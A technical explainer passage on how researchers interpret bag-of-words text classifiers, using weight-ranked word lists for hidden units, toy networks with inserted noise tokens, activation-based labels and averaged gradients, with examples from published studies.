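# What text classifiers respond to: word lists for hidden units and tests with meaningless tokens

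## Bag-of-words classifiers and what a hidden unit computes

A text classifier is a program that sorts documents into categories, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or news stories by subject. One long-standing kind is a small neural network whose input is a bag of words, which records the presence or count of each vocabulary word in the document but not word order. Developers train the network on documents that people have labelled, adjusting its weights, often millions of them, until its output mostly agrees with the labels. This produces a working classifier but doesn't show which words affect its output.

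Researchers have two fairly simple ways to find out what a text classifier responds to. They can list the words with the strongest weights into each hidden unit, which is an intermediate node in the network. They can also insert a meaningless token into a document and measure how much the output changes. Both methods rely on the same short calculation, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers, then into hidden unit values, and finally into a score.

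Bag-of-words networks are no longer the most accurate text classifiers, but they come close when sorting texts by topic. *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (Scherp, Diera and colleagues, 2022), a review whose current version covers methods up to May 2026, lists a network with one wide hidden layer at 97.3% accuracy on an eight-class set of Reuters news stories. BERT, a pre-trained language model that takes word order into account, reaches 98.0%. On posts from 20 newsgroups, the bag-of-words network reaches 83.3% and BERT 87.2%. The gap is much wider when the task is to mark single sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, where the network reaches 76.7% and BERT 86.6%.

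Word order probably accounts for part of that gap. Galke and Scherp (2021), in *Bag-of-Words vs. Graph vs. Sequence in Text Classification*, removed BERT's information about word positions. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% on the film reviews and to 81.5% on the newsgroup posts, where it did worse than the bag-of-words network. The comparison is imperfect because BERT had learned with word positions before they were removed.

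### From a sentence to a vector

The input to a bag-of-words classifier is a vector, an ordered list of numbers with one position for each vocabulary word. The simplest coding uses 1 for a word that is present and 0 for a word that is absent. If the vocabulary is wheat, harvest, oil, barrel and said, the sentence "Wheat rose after the wheat harvest, traders said" becomes (1, 1, 0, 0, 1). Counting occurrences instead gives (2, 1, 0, 0, 1), because "wheat" appears twice.

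The words "rose", "after", "the" and "traders" are outside this vocabulary, so the vector omits them. JetBrains' tutorial *Using Bag-of-Words With PyCharm* warns that standard software drops, without notice, any word that did not occur in the training documents. The vector also omits word order, so "Wheat rose after oil fell" and "oil rose after wheat fell" produce identical vectors.

Raw counts give a lot of weight to words such as "said", which occur in almost every news story. A common remedy is tf-idf (term frequency times inverse document frequency). It multiplies a word's count by log(N/n), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. The table applies tf-idf to the example sentence, using natural logarithms and an invented collection of 1,000 articles.

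| Word | Presence | Count | Articles containing it | log(N/n) | tf-idf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wheat | 1 | 2 | 50 | 3.00 | 5.99 |
| harvest | 1 | 1 | 20 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| oil | 0 | 0 | 100 | 2.30 | 0 |
| barrel | 0 | 0 | 40 | 3.22 | 0 |
| said | 1 | 1 | 800 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

"Harvest" and "said" both occur once, but "harvest" now has a value about 17 times as large.

The formula has several versions. *Classifying movie genres by analyzing text reviews* (2018) replaces the plain count with 0.5 + 0.5 × (the word's count / the highest count of any word in the document). In the example this gives 1 for "wheat" and 0.75 for "harvest" and "said". The formula makes sense only for words that occur in the document, since it would give 0.5 to every absent word. Under this version a word's value depends on the rest of the document. Adding three copies of a new token would lower "wheat" from 1 to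 0.83, even if the network gave the new token a weight of zero. An experimenter who inserts tokens therefore has to know which coding the classifier uses.

The effect of tf-idf on accuracy varies by dataset. For the wide network, Scherp and colleagues report that tf-idf raises accuracy by about one point on the newsgroup posts and lowers it very slightly on the eight-class Reuters set. On the Reuters set where a story can have several labels, tf-idf raises the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrong labels, from 80.4 to 88.2. That difference may overstate the benefit of tf-idf, because they used the same learning rate with and without it and had noticed that this rate suited tf-idf.

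### What a hidden unit computes

A hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function. In most of the networks discussed here it computes

h = max(0, w·x + b)

where x is the document vector, w holds one incoming weight for each vocabulary word, and b is the constant, or bias. The expression w·x means: multiply each word's value by its weight and add up the results. If the total is negative, the unit outputs zero. The outgoing weights then determine how much the unit's output adds to, or subtracts from, the score of each class.

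The number of hidden units varies widely. *Tuning Traditional Language Processing Approaches for Pashto Text Classification* (2023) used 20, and Galke and Scherp used 1,024. Their network has 31.3 million parameters, nearly all of them incoming weights. Galke and Scherp split text using BERT's method, which produces fragments of words, so a list of the network's strongest inputs would include fragments as well as whole words.

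Logistic regression, by comparison, has no hidden units. Handler, Blodgett and O'Connor (2016), in *Visualizing textual models with in-text and word-as-pixel highlighting*, write its score as a bias plus the sum of each word's weight times its count. The score is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two classes. Deleting one occurrence of a word lowers the score by exactly that word's weight, whatever else the document contains. Handler and colleagues add that this effect is no longer uniform if developers take the logarithm of the counts or record only whether each word is present. If only presence is recorded, for example, a second "wheat" doesn't change the score.

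A hidden layer also makes a word's effect non-uniform because each unit outputs zero when its sum is negative. One more occurrence of a word changes the unit's output by the full weight when the sum is well above zero, and not at all when it is well below. With count inputs, an incoming weight is therefore the most that one occurrence can change the unit's output, and the actual change depends on the document.

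Hidden units would add little without the cut-off, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. Mai, Galke and Scherp tested this in *Using Deep Learning for Title-Based Semantic Subject Indexing* (2018) on a network that assigns subject headings to publications, and found that removing the nonlinear function made classification considerably worse.

The last step turns scores into a decision. A sigmoid output converts a single score z into a number between 0 and 1, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which users commonly read as the probability of a class. A softmax output takes one score per class, raises e to the power of each, and divides each result by their total, so that the outputs are positive and add up to 1. Softmax suits tasks where each document belongs to exactly one class. For tasks where a document may have several labels, Scherp and colleagues say the usual method is to use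 one sigmoid per label and assign each label whose output exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. If no output exceeds the threshold, the document gets no label.

### Why each weight belongs to one word

In a bag-of-words network, each input position stands for one vocabulary word. Each of a hidden unit's incoming weights therefore corresponds to a single word, and sorting the weights gives a ranked list of words.

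This stops working once developers replace words with dense vectors, or embeddings. Each vector describes a word by a few hundred numbers, chosen so that words with similar uses have similar numbers. The network's input might then be the average of the vectors of all the words in the document. Every word contributes to every input position, so no weight belongs to a particular word.

Researchers can still rank words for a hidden unit by taking the dot product of the unit's weight vector with each word's vector. *Neural Networks as Explicit Word-Based Rules* (2019) did this for the filters of a convolutional network, which play a role similar to hidden units. One filter scored 12.2 for "perfect", 5.3 for "brilliant" and 5.0 for "innocent". Such scores are harder to interpret than the weights of a bag-of-words unit, because words with nearly the same vector get nearly the same score. A word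 may therefore rank high because its vector is close to those of other high-scoring words, and not because of anything in the labelled documents.

Dense vectors don't guarantee better results either. When Galke and Scherp used GloVe, a published set of word vectors, as input to their wide network, accuracy on the newsgroup posts dropped from 83.3% to 76.8%.

### Two toy networks

In an invented example, a classifier separates news stories about grain from stories about oil, and a positive score means grain. Its inputs are the counts of five ordinary words and two noise tokens, zq1 and zq2. Noise tokens are artificial strings with no meaning that an experimenter inserts without regard to the document's class.

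One network is unconstrained, so its weights can be positive or negative, and nothing in training limits how strongly it reacts to a token. It has two hidden units, A and B, and its score is A − B. The other network is constrained so that its weights cannot be negative, which training can enforce by resetting negative weights to zero. It has one hidden unit, C, and its score is C − 1.0. The constant can be negative because the constraint applies only to weights. All hidden units have a bias of 0. The weights are made up for illustration.

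| Unit | wheat | harvest | oil | barrel | said | zq1 | zq2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | −1.8 | −1.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| B | −1.0 | −0.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

For the document "wheat said", unit A computes 2.0 + 0.1 = 2.1. Unit B's sum is −1.0 + 0.2 = −0.8, so its output is 0 and the unconstrained score is 2.1. Unit C also gives 2.1, so the constrained score is 1.1. For "oil said", unit A's sum is −1.7, so its output is 0. Unit B gives 1.6 + 0.2 = 1.8, so the unconstrained score is −1.8. Unit C gives only the 0.1 from "said", so the constrained score is −0.9. Both networks classify both documents correctly.

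The two networks classify the document as an oil story for different reasons. The unconstrained network has a hidden unit for oil words. In the constrained network, "oil" has a weight of zero, and the document counts as an oil story only because it contains no grain words. A document containing only the word "said" would get the same score of −0.9.

The unconstrained and constrained scores give different predictions for a document that mentions both commodities. For "wheat oil said", unit A gives 0.3 and unit B gives 0.8, so the unconstrained score is −0.5 and the prediction is oil. The constrained score is 1.1, as if "oil" were not there, and the prediction is grain. "Wheat" has a weight of 2.0 into unit A, but because of the cut-off, adding it to "oil said" raises that unit's output by only 0.3.

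The two networks' scores are on different scales. Between "wheat said" and "oil said", the unconstrained network's score changes by 3.9 and the constrained network's by 2.0. A shift of 0.3 is therefore a larger share of the range in the constrained network, and any comparison of how strongly the two networks react to a token has to account for this.

### The document collections

Most of the experiments on real text use a few public collections. One of these, Reuters-21578, contains Reuters newswire stories from 1987, labeled by subject, according to the UCI KDD Archive's *Reuters-21578 Text Categorization Collection* (1999). The toy task takes its classes, "grain" and "crude", from this collection. Both are among the ten largest categories in the version that the Czech research institute UTIA distributes as *Reuters-21578 text categorization collection*. The blogger Martin Thoma counts 433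 training stories for grain and 389 for crude in a widely used split.

The 20 Newsgroups collection contains 1,000 messages from each of 20 Usenet discussion groups. The UCI KDD Archive's *20 Newsgroups* (1999) notes that the messages still have their headers, signatures and quoted passages, so a classifier can learn to recognise a regular contributor's name instead of the topic.

The TREC spam collections come from the Text REtrieval Conference, an evaluation series run by the US standards institute NIST. In the 2007 round, each filter had to label every email as spam or "ham" (legitimate mail) and score how likely it was to be spam (NIST, *Overview*). The 2005 collection has 92,189 messages (University of Waterloo, *About the 2005 TREC Public Spam Corpus*), the English part of the 2006 collection has 37,822 (Virus Bulletin, *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, 2007), and the 2007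 collection has 75,419 (Cormack and Lynam, *TREC 2007 Public Corpus*, 2007). About 57% of the messages are spam in the 2005 collection and about two thirds in the two later ones.

### Two questions about a trained network

A natural way to describe a hidden unit is to list the words that drive it. *Sparse Boltzmann Machines with Structure Learning as Applied to Text Analysis* (2016), which uses a related type of network, describes one hidden unit by the words "pixel pca image pixels images", a topic most readers could name at once. Another of its lists, "george_bush laura_bush bill_clinton tournament jew", is much harder to name.

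Knowing what a classifier responds to can help explain its errors. Handler and colleagues examined langid.py, a program that identifies the language of a text from short sequences of letters. It had labelled 17% of a set of American Twitter messages as non-English, although nearly all of them were in English. The researchers coloured each letter by its weight and found that one reason was the slang term "lmao", which ends in "ao", a common Portuguese ending.

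High accuracy does not rule out that the network also responds to input that carries no information. JetBrains trained a network with 5,000 hidden units on news articles, first with a vocabulary of 59,544 words and then, after several cleaning steps, with 20,000. Accuracy on held-out articles was about 92% both times. JetBrains concluded that the extra words had mostly been noise, though they may equally have repeated what other words already conveyed. Either way, the larger network had nearly 200 million more incoming weights with no visible benefit, and its accuracy does not show what those weights do when their words appear.

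Rare words make the problem more likely. Thoma counts 35,247 different words in the Reuters training stories, and only 12,017 remain after he removes the most common ones and those with fewer than five occurrences. The labelled examples provide little evidence for what weight a word should have if it occurs only once or twice. If a token never occurs in training, the examples never change its weights, which stay at their random starting values unless some other rule shrinks them.

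## Listing the words with the strongest weights into a hidden unit

In a bag-of-words network each incoming weight belongs to one word, so a researcher who has the trained weights can describe a hidden unit without running the network on any documents. The usual procedure is:

1. Take the incoming weights of one hidden unit, one for each vocabulary word.
2. Sort them, either by value or by absolute value, which ignores the minus sign.
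3. Choose a cut-off, such as the first ten words.
4. Read the words and decide whether they suggest a common subject.
5. Check the unit's outgoing weights to see which class it supports.

The table shows three ways of ranking the words for unit A of the toy network, which separates grain stories from oil stories.

| Ranking for unit A | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most positive weight | wheat (2.0) | harvest (1.5) | zq1 (0.3) |
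| Most negative weight | oil (−1.8) | barrel (−1.2) | zq2 (−0.3) |
| Largest absolute weight | wheat (2.0) | oil (−1.8) | harvest (1.5) |

The words "wheat" and "harvest" suggest that the unit responds to grain stories. Its outgoing weight is +1, so a higher output raises the grain score. The largest positive weights into unit B come from "oil", "barrel" and zq2. Its outgoing weight is −1, so a higher output moves the score towards oil.

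The noise token zq1 ranks third for unit A, although its weight is only a fifth that of "harvest". Only four words have positive weights, and a list of fixed length includes words even if their weights are small. Cutting the list off after "harvest", where the weights drop sharply, would exclude the token. Published lists often omit the weights, so readers cannot see such a drop.

Words below the cut-off can also matter when there are many of them. If one listed word has a weight of 1.0 into a unit and every unlisted word has a weight of 0.02, then in a document with that listed word and 92 unlisted ones, the unlisted words contribute 1.84 in total, more than the listed word does.

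With a softmax output, each unit has one outgoing weight per class, and only the differences between these weights affect the prediction. A unit with outgoing weights of 1.2 to grain, 1.2 to crude and −0.5 to trade helps separate grain and crude stories from trade stories, but has no effect on the choice between grain and crude. In a network with a second hidden layer, a first-layer unit's outgoing weights lead to other hidden units, which makes its word list harder to connect with a class.

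One shortcut is to multiply a word's incoming weight by the unit's outgoing weight and add up the results for all units. For "wheat" this gives 2.0 from unit A and 1.0 from unit B, or 3.0 in total. But adding "wheat" to a document that contains only "said" raises the score by only 2.2, from −0.1 to 2.1. Unit B's output was already only 0.2, so "wheat" could lower it by at most 0.2.

### Positive, negative and absolute weights

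Ranking by positive weight lists only words that raise a unit's output, while ranking by absolute weight also includes words that strongly lower it. For example, "oil" lowers unit A's output. If a researcher published the unit's absolute ranking without signs, as "wheat, oil, harvest", readers would probably conclude that the unit responds to commodities in general.

Positive and negative weights of the same size don't have the same effect either, because the toy units cut off at zero. Units of this kind are called rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Adding "oil" to "wheat said" lowers unit A's output by the full 1.8. Adding it to a document that contains only "said" lowers the output by just 0.1, because the output can't go below zero. A negative weight into a ReLU therefore lowers the output only in documents where other words, or the bias, raise the sum above zero.

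Listing the most positive and most negative words separately avoids the confusion about signs. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2018) did this in *Semi-orthogonal Non-negative Matrix Factorization with an Application in Text Mining*, using notes that nurses typed when patients arrived at an emergency department. Their method finds "topics", each with a positive or negative weight for every word. These topics are not hidden units, but researchers can sort their weights in the same way. In notes about possible strokes, one topic's most positive words were "equal", "grip", "strong", "steady" and "strength", and its most negative were "hours", "tingly", "unsteady", "sudden" and "yesterday". Ranking the words by absolute weight would have put "steady" and "unsteady" in the same list.

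The same work also shows how easily a reader can misinterpret a list. For leg injuries, one topic's most positive words were "knee", "pedal", "puls" (short for "pulse"), "strong" and "fell". Li and colleagues read this as knee injuries from cycling. But nurses commonly check the pedal pulse, the pulse in the foot, after a leg injury, and that is a more likely reason for "pedal" to appear with "puls" and "strong". The list doesn't show the words in context, so a researcher would have to go back to the notes to find out.

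If a hidden unit uses tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1, reversing the signs of its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. This swaps the unit's positive and negative word lists, so a researcher who prints only positive weights could get either list, depending on how training went. ReLU units don't have this ambiguity, and if weights can't be negative, signed and absolute rankings are the same.

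### Word lists in earlier text models

Much of the practice comes from work on models that learn from unlabelled documents which words tend to occur together. Researchers wanted to know whether the hidden units in these models corresponded to recognisable subjects.

A list for a single unit would have had little meaning in one early model, a two-layer network that connects word counts to hidden variables. Welling, Rosen-Zvi and Hinton (2004) described the model in *Exponential Family Harmoniums with an Application to Information Retrieval*. They showed that its weights can be rotated, which mixes those of different units, without changing the probability that the model assigns to any document. In a simplified version, one unit has a weight of 2 for "wheat" and another has a weight of 2 for "oil". After a rotation, one unit has a weight of 1.41 for both words, and the other has 1.41 for "wheat"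 and −1.41 for "oil". The lists are now different, although the model describes the documents equally well.

Welling and colleagues dealt with this by choosing one rotation, based on how the hidden values varied across documents. They also tested the model as a whole to show that it had learned relationships between words. When they fixed "drive", "driver" and "car" as present, the most probable words included "engine", "dealer", "honda" and "bmw". The choice of rotation does not affect the result of this test.

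The hidden units in *Replicated Softmax* (Salakhutdinov and Hinton, 2009) are either on or off. When a unit switches on, it multiplies the relative probability of each word by e raised to the power of that word's weight. A weight of 2.0 therefore multiplies a word's probability by about 7.4 relative to that of a word with a weight of zero. In the paper's example, units for the topics "government", "mafia" and "playboy" can together make "Berlusconi" very probable, although none of them predicts the name nearly as strongly alone. The model can therefore make a word very probable even if the word doesn't rank high for any single unit. Salakhutdinov and Hinton evaluated the model by how well it predicted the words of new documents and retrieved similar documents.

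Larochelle and Lauly (2012) built on this work in *A Neural Autoregressive Topic Model* with DocNADE, a model that predicts each word of a document from the words before it. For a bag of words, they put the words in random order. They evaluated the model with numerical tests and by inspecting what its hidden units had learned.

A later paper on the same model, *Document Neural Autoregressive Distribution Estimation* (2016), explicitly describes selecting the words with the strongest positive connections to each hidden unit. It lists ten words for each of four units from a model trained on the 20 Newsgroups collection. One list begins "jesus, atheism, christianity, christ" and another "shuttle, orbit, lunar, spacecraft". The other two concern sports and encryption. All four match subjects of the newsgroups, although the model was trained without the group labels.

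Even these lists contain a few odd words. The encryption list includes "rutgers", the name of an American university, and the religion list includes "athos". Both probably come from email addresses, since the messages in this collection still have their headers.

The researchers found the lists harder to interpret when they used tanh units or added more hidden layers. The deeper versions still retrieved similar documents very well, and those with two or three hidden layers did better than every other method tested on the newsgroup posts. A model can evidently represent documents well without units that people can interpret. Four readable units also don't show that the rest are readable.

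### The adversarial document model

In *Modeling documents with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Glover (2016) applied the method to another model of the 20 Newsgroups collection, made up of two networks that train against each other. One network produces artificial documents. The other learns to reconstruct real documents accurately from versions with 40% of the inputs set to zero, and to reconstruct the artificial ones badly. The reconstructing network has 50 hidden units and a vocabulary of 2,000 words. Because the model has no classes, the hidden units' outgoing weights lead back to words, and the last step of the procedure doesn't apply.

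Glover ranked words by absolute weight and published ten words for each of three selected units:

| Glover's label | Words with the largest absolute weights |
|---|---|
| Computing | windows, pc, modem, scsi, quadra, floppy, xlib, vga, xterm, shipping |
| Sports | hockey, season, players, baseball, rangers, braves, leafs, sale, handgun, bike |
| Religion | christians, windows, atheists, waco, batf, christ, heart, arguments, bike, rangers |

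The computing list is easy to recognise, apart from "shipping". The religion list is much less clear. "Christians", "atheists" and "christ" fit the label, and "waco" and "batf" probably refer to the 1993 siege of a religious group in Waco, Texas, which began with a raid by the BATF, a US federal agency. "Windows", in second place, is hard to explain, as are "bike" and "rangers". Glover points to the last two as evidence that the strongest words for a unit don't necessarily belong to one topic.

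One possible explanation is that the unit responds to several unrelated subjects, as Glover's comment suggests. Another is that "windows", "bike" and "rangers" have negative weights, so their presence lowers the unit's output. The unit would then distinguish posts about religion from posts about computers, motorcycles and sports. The published lists omit the signs of the weights, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. Listing the words with positive and negative weights separately would have settled this with no extra work.

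Glover used the lists as evidence that the model had learned some interpretable structure, even though nothing in its training encouraged this. He also tested how well the model retrieved similar documents, and it did worse than DocNADE. Researchers have since developed scores for how coherent a word list is, so judging a list depends less on one person's reading.

### Why the size of a weight can mislead

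A ReLU's weights have no fixed scale. Multiplying all its incoming weights and its bias by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels the change. With c = 10, unit A has a weight of 20 for "wheat" and an outgoing weight of 0.1. For "wheat said" its output is 21, which adds 2.1 to the score, the same as before.

This makes comparisons between units unreliable, though it doesn't change the order of words within a unit's list. After the change, "said" has a weight of 1.0 into unit A, compared with 1.6 for "oil" into unit B. A search for all weights of at least 1.0 would now include "said", although the network computes the same scores. Multiplying a word's incoming weight by the unit's outgoing weight avoids the problem, because c cancels out.

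Training can set the scale for reasons that have little to do with the documents. Developers often keep weights small by penalising the sum of their squares. For unit A this penalty is lowest when c is about 0.55, which gives "wheat" an incoming weight of 1.10 and the unit an outgoing weight of 1.83. Penalising only the incoming weights would make them smaller and the outgoing weights larger.

Another problem is that the scale of the inputs can reorder the words within a single list. If a developer doubles a word's input values and halves its weight, the unit computes the same sum. Switching from counts to tf-idf, which gives higher values to rarer words, multiplies each word's input by a different number. The table uses the multipliers from the invented collection of 1,000 articles and shows the weights that would keep unit A's output the same. It leaves out the noise tokens, which don't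 occur in that collection.

| Word | Weight with counts | tf-idf multiplier | Equivalent weight with tf-idf |
|---|---|---|---|
| wheat | 2.0 | 3.00 | 0.67 |
| harvest | 1.5 | 3.91 | 0.38 |
| said | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| oil | −1.8 | 2.30 | −0.78 |
| barrel | −1.2 | 3.22 | −0.37 |

"Said" now ranks above "harvest" by positive weight, and "oil" replaces "wheat" at the top by absolute weight. A network actually trained on tf-idf inputs would probably have somewhat different weights, but the example shows that two identical units can have different lists. Researchers who publish a list should therefore state how they coded the documents.

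#### Frequent words

The size of a weight doesn't show how often the word occurs. "Wheat" has 20 times the weight of "said" into unit A, but if "said" occurs 3 times in an average article and "wheat" 0.1 times, "said" adds an average of 0.3 to the unit's sum and "wheat" adds 0.2.

Multiplying each weight by the word's average count would correct for this, but it would rank "said" above "wheat", which doesn't help show how a classifier separates articles. Most articles contain "said", so it adds a similar amount to most sums and has much the same effect as a slightly higher bias. "Wheat" occurs twice in each of 50 articles, where it adds 4.0, and never in the other 950.

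Multiplying a word's weight by the standard deviation of its count accounts for how much the count varies between articles. The result is 0.87 for "wheat", and 0.2 for "said" if the standard deviation of its count is 2. This calculation requires documents as well as weights, as do lists based on activations or gradients.

Frequency can also affect the weights themselves during training. *KATE* (2017) lists the ten words with the strongest connection to each of the 20 hidden units in a plain autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a hidden layer. The researchers reduced words to their stems and trained the network on the 20 Newsgroups collection. "Line", "subject" and "organ" were the top three words for all 20 units, probably from the header fields "Lines", "Subject" and "Organization".

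An autoencoder has to reproduce words that occur in nearly every document, so large weights for those words help it. A classifier gains little from such words because they don't distinguish the classes, so the problem is likely to be less severe in classifiers.

*KATE* addressed the problem by making hidden units compete during training. For each document, the six units with the strongest responses remained active. The network set the others to zero and added a multiple of their activation to those six. One unit's list then began "god, christian, jesu, moral", although it also contained "rutger" and "apr", which look like parts of an address and a date. A simpler method that kept the six strongest responses without this transfer helped less, and "line", "subject", "organ" and "white" were still the top four words for six units. The words were listed the same way in each case, so the improvement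 came from the weights.

#### Words that occur together

When two words always occur together and equally often, the documents determine only the sum of their weights. If this were true of "wheat" and "harvest", unit A would compute the same output with weights of 2.0 and 1.5, 3.5 and 0, or 10 and −6.5. The weights learned in training would then depend on the starting weights and any penalty.

A penalty on squared weights favours splitting a total weight equally between related words. For a total of 3.5, the squares add up to 12.25 for weights of 3.5 and 0, 6.25 for 2.0 and 1.5, and 6.125 for two weights of 1.75. With the equal split, "oil" at −1.8 would rank first by absolute weight, even though "wheat" and "harvest" together have almost twice its effect. A group of related words can therefore drop below a cut-off while a single word with less influence than the group stays on the list.

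A penalty on absolute weights is 3.5 for any split between "wheat" and "harvest" in which neither weight is negative. Training may therefore keep "wheat" and set "harvest" to zero, or do the opposite. A reader who doesn't find "harvest" on the list might conclude that the network learned nothing from harvest stories.

Few pairs of words always appear in the same documents, though the words in names such as "Saudi Arabia" nearly always do. The choice of weights matters when a new document contains only one of the two words. If "wheat" has a weight of 3.5 and "harvest" has a weight of 0, the word "harvest" would add nothing to unit A's sum in a story that doesn't mention wheat.

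### Reading the weights of a hip-fracture classifier

In *A Variational Approach to Unsupervised Sentiment Analysis*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2020) trained several classifiers to decide whether a radiology report from Hong Kong's public hospitals describes a hip fracture. The classifiers learned from pairs of words, such as "trochanter" (part of the thigh bone) and "fractured", without being given the correct labels. The bag-of-words version classified 91.1% of the test reports correctly, compared with 96.8% for logistic regression trained with labels.

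The bag-of-words version has no hidden layer. Each word has one weight for the fracture class and another for the no-fracture class, so words can be ranked directly for each class. Zeng and colleagues published the 20 words with the largest weights for each class. The fracture list includes "fracture", "injury" and "pain". The no-fracture list has "no" in second place and also includes "intact".

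Most of the words don't distinguish the classes, however. The two lists of 20 words share 15, including "fracture", and "hip" is first on both. Zeng and colleagues suspect that neutral words such as "hip" and "left" have large weights because they are frequent. Ranking words by the difference between their two weights would have removed those that support both classes equally.

The lists still help explain some of the classifier's errors. Many of the reports in which it missed a fracture contained both "no" and "fracture", as in "no lesion, there is fracture". The word "no" counted as evidence against a fracture even though it referred to the lesion. The classifier also reported a fracture for a patient who had only an old, healed injury. Zeng and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate injuries with fractures.

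The classifier cannot have learned the phrase "no fracture", even if "no" and "fracture" both appear near the top of the no-fracture list. The reports "no lesion, there is fracture" and "no fracture, there is lesion" have the same bag-of-words vector, so any bag-of-words network must produce the same output for both, however many hidden units it has.

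## Word lists from activations, gradients and relevance scores

An incoming weight shows how a word affects a hidden unit only if the unit receives the word directly. In a network with two hidden layers, the second layer receives the outputs of the first, so its incoming weights apply to those outputs and not to words. Suppose a second-layer unit D in the toy network computes max(0, A − B). If A and D are active (their outputs are above zero), one more "wheat" raises D by 2.0 when B is inactive and by up to 3.0 when B is active, so no single weight describes the effect of "wheat" on D. With 100 units in each hidden layer, a word can affect the score along 10,000 paths, and each path contributes only in documents that activate both of its units.

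Word vectors cause a similar problem even in the first layer, because every word contributes to every input position. In *Interpreting Deep Models for Text Analysis via Optimization and Regularization Methods*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2019) started with random input vectors and adjusted them until part of a hidden layer responded strongly in the way it had responded to a real sentence. They then listed the words whose vectors were closest to the result. The list is an approximation because the resulting vectors may not match any actual word.

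Researchers can also run the trained network on real documents and rank words by how the network responds.

### Words from the documents that activate a unit

One approach is to record a unit's output for every document and list the words that are typical of the documents with the highest outputs. Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025), in *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, did this for a network that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. The network reads the words in order, has a last hidden layer of 64 units, or neurons, and classifies 90% of test articles correctly. If a neuron's output is h and its highest output on any test article is h_max, the method compares two sets of articles:

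- positive set: h ≥ 0.8 × h_max
- negative set: h ≤ 0.2 × h_max

Das and colleagues took the terms with the highest tf-idf values in the positive set and dropped those also common in the negative set. They then matched the remaining terms to nouns in WordNet, a database of word meanings, to produce labels such as "software, code, internet".

Eleven neurons never became active or produced no nouns. For the other 53, GPT-4 wrote sentences with and without the concepts in the label. The researchers accepted a label if at least 80% of the sentences that contained its concepts activated the neuron strongly. Of the 53 labels, 31 passed, and 25 of those passed again with new sentences. For 23 of them, the difference between the two kinds of sentences was statistically significant.

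Many of these labels are nearly identical. Seven of the 25 neurons have the label "Iraq, Gaza Strip, Baghdad" in some order, six have labels about software, and another seven have labels about games, leagues or activities. The labels are often hardly more specific than the four classes, as one might expect in the last layer before the output.

Most neurons still have no validated label. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) lists validated labels for 23 of 64 neurons in a text classifier, 19 of 64 in an image classifier, and 7 and 9 of 32 in two audio classifiers.

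A word can also be typical of these documents without affecting the unit. Grain stories might give amounts in tonnes and oil stories in barrels, so "tonnes" could rank high for unit C in a list drawn from the full text of the articles, even though it is outside the toy vocabulary and so cannot affect any unit. Dropping words that are common in the negative set wouldn't remove "tonnes", because it would be rare in the oil stories.

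The threshold is also sensitive to single documents. If one article contains "wheat" 20 times and no other vocabulary word, unit A's output for it is 40, and only articles with an output of at least 32 enter the positive set.

### Averaged gradients

The gradient of a score with respect to a word is the rate at which the score changes when the word's input value rises slightly. For a score f, a word k and N documents, the gradient in one document x and the average over all documents are

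g_k(x) = ∂f(x)/∂x_k

ḡ_k = (1/N) × Σ g_k(x)

In a network with one layer of ReLUs, the gradient for a word is the sum, over the active units, of the word's weight into the unit times the unit's outgoing weight. The table shows these gradients for the unconstrained toy network's score in three documents.

| Word | "wheat said" | "oil said" | "wheat oil said" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wheat | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.00 |
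| harvest | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.33 |
| oil | −1.8 | −1.6 | −3.4 | −2.27 |
| barrel | −1.2 | −1.4 | −2.6 | −1.73 |
| said | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.07 |

Researchers can compute the gradient of a single unit in the same way. In "oil said", the gradient of unit A with respect to "wheat" is zero, although "wheat" has the unit's largest weight. This is because the unit's sum is −1.7, and a slight increase in "wheat" leaves it below zero. Adding a whole occurrence of "wheat" brings the sum to 0.3, a small effect that the gradient does not reflect.

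Averaging gradients across documents doesn't change the order of the word list for a unit in the first layer. Each word's gradient equals its weight when a document activates the unit and zero otherwise, so the average is the weight times the share of documents that activate the unit. Unit A is active in two of the three documents, which gives 1.33 for "wheat" and 1.0 for "harvest". Averaged gradients are therefore more useful for deeper units and for the network's output.

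#### Hechtlinger's test

In *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient*, Hechtlinger (2016) trained a bag-of-words network with two hidden layers to label film reviews as positive or negative. Its inputs recorded only whether each word was present, and it labelled 85.4% of 25,000 test reviews correctly. The words with the highest averaged gradients were "excellent" (0.096), "great" (0.091) and "perfect" (0.085). Those with the lowest were "worst" (−0.160), "waste" (−0.117) and "boring" (−0.105).

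Hechtlinger then used the averages as a linear classifier, which adds up ḡ for the words in a review and labels the review positive if the total is above zero. It gave the same label as the network for 24,907 of the 25,000 reviews (99.6%), so its accuracy is within 0.4 percentage points of the network's.

The test shows that the network was close to linear on this data, at least in the labels it assigned. Linear classifiers do well on other collections too. *What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017) reports 80.1% accuracy for a linear bag-of-words classifier on the 20 Newsgroups posts and 80.2% for the best of three convolutional networks.

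The averages can predict the same labels as the network even if the scores differ or a word's effect varies between reviews. In the toy table, for example, the averages give the same prediction as the toy network for all three documents, although the gradient for "wheat" varies from 1.0 to 3.0. Hechtlinger computed the averages on the same reviews that he used to measure agreement, so agreement on new reviews might be slightly lower.

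The test also provides very little information about single hidden units, because their effects can cancel out. Suppose one unit computes max(0, 2 × wheat + 5 × said), another computes max(0, 5 × said), and the score is the first minus the second. With word counts as inputs, the score is exactly 2 × wheat. A linear classifier would match this network on every document, and the averaged gradient for "said" would be zero, yet "said" would top both units' word lists.

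#### Gradients with word vectors

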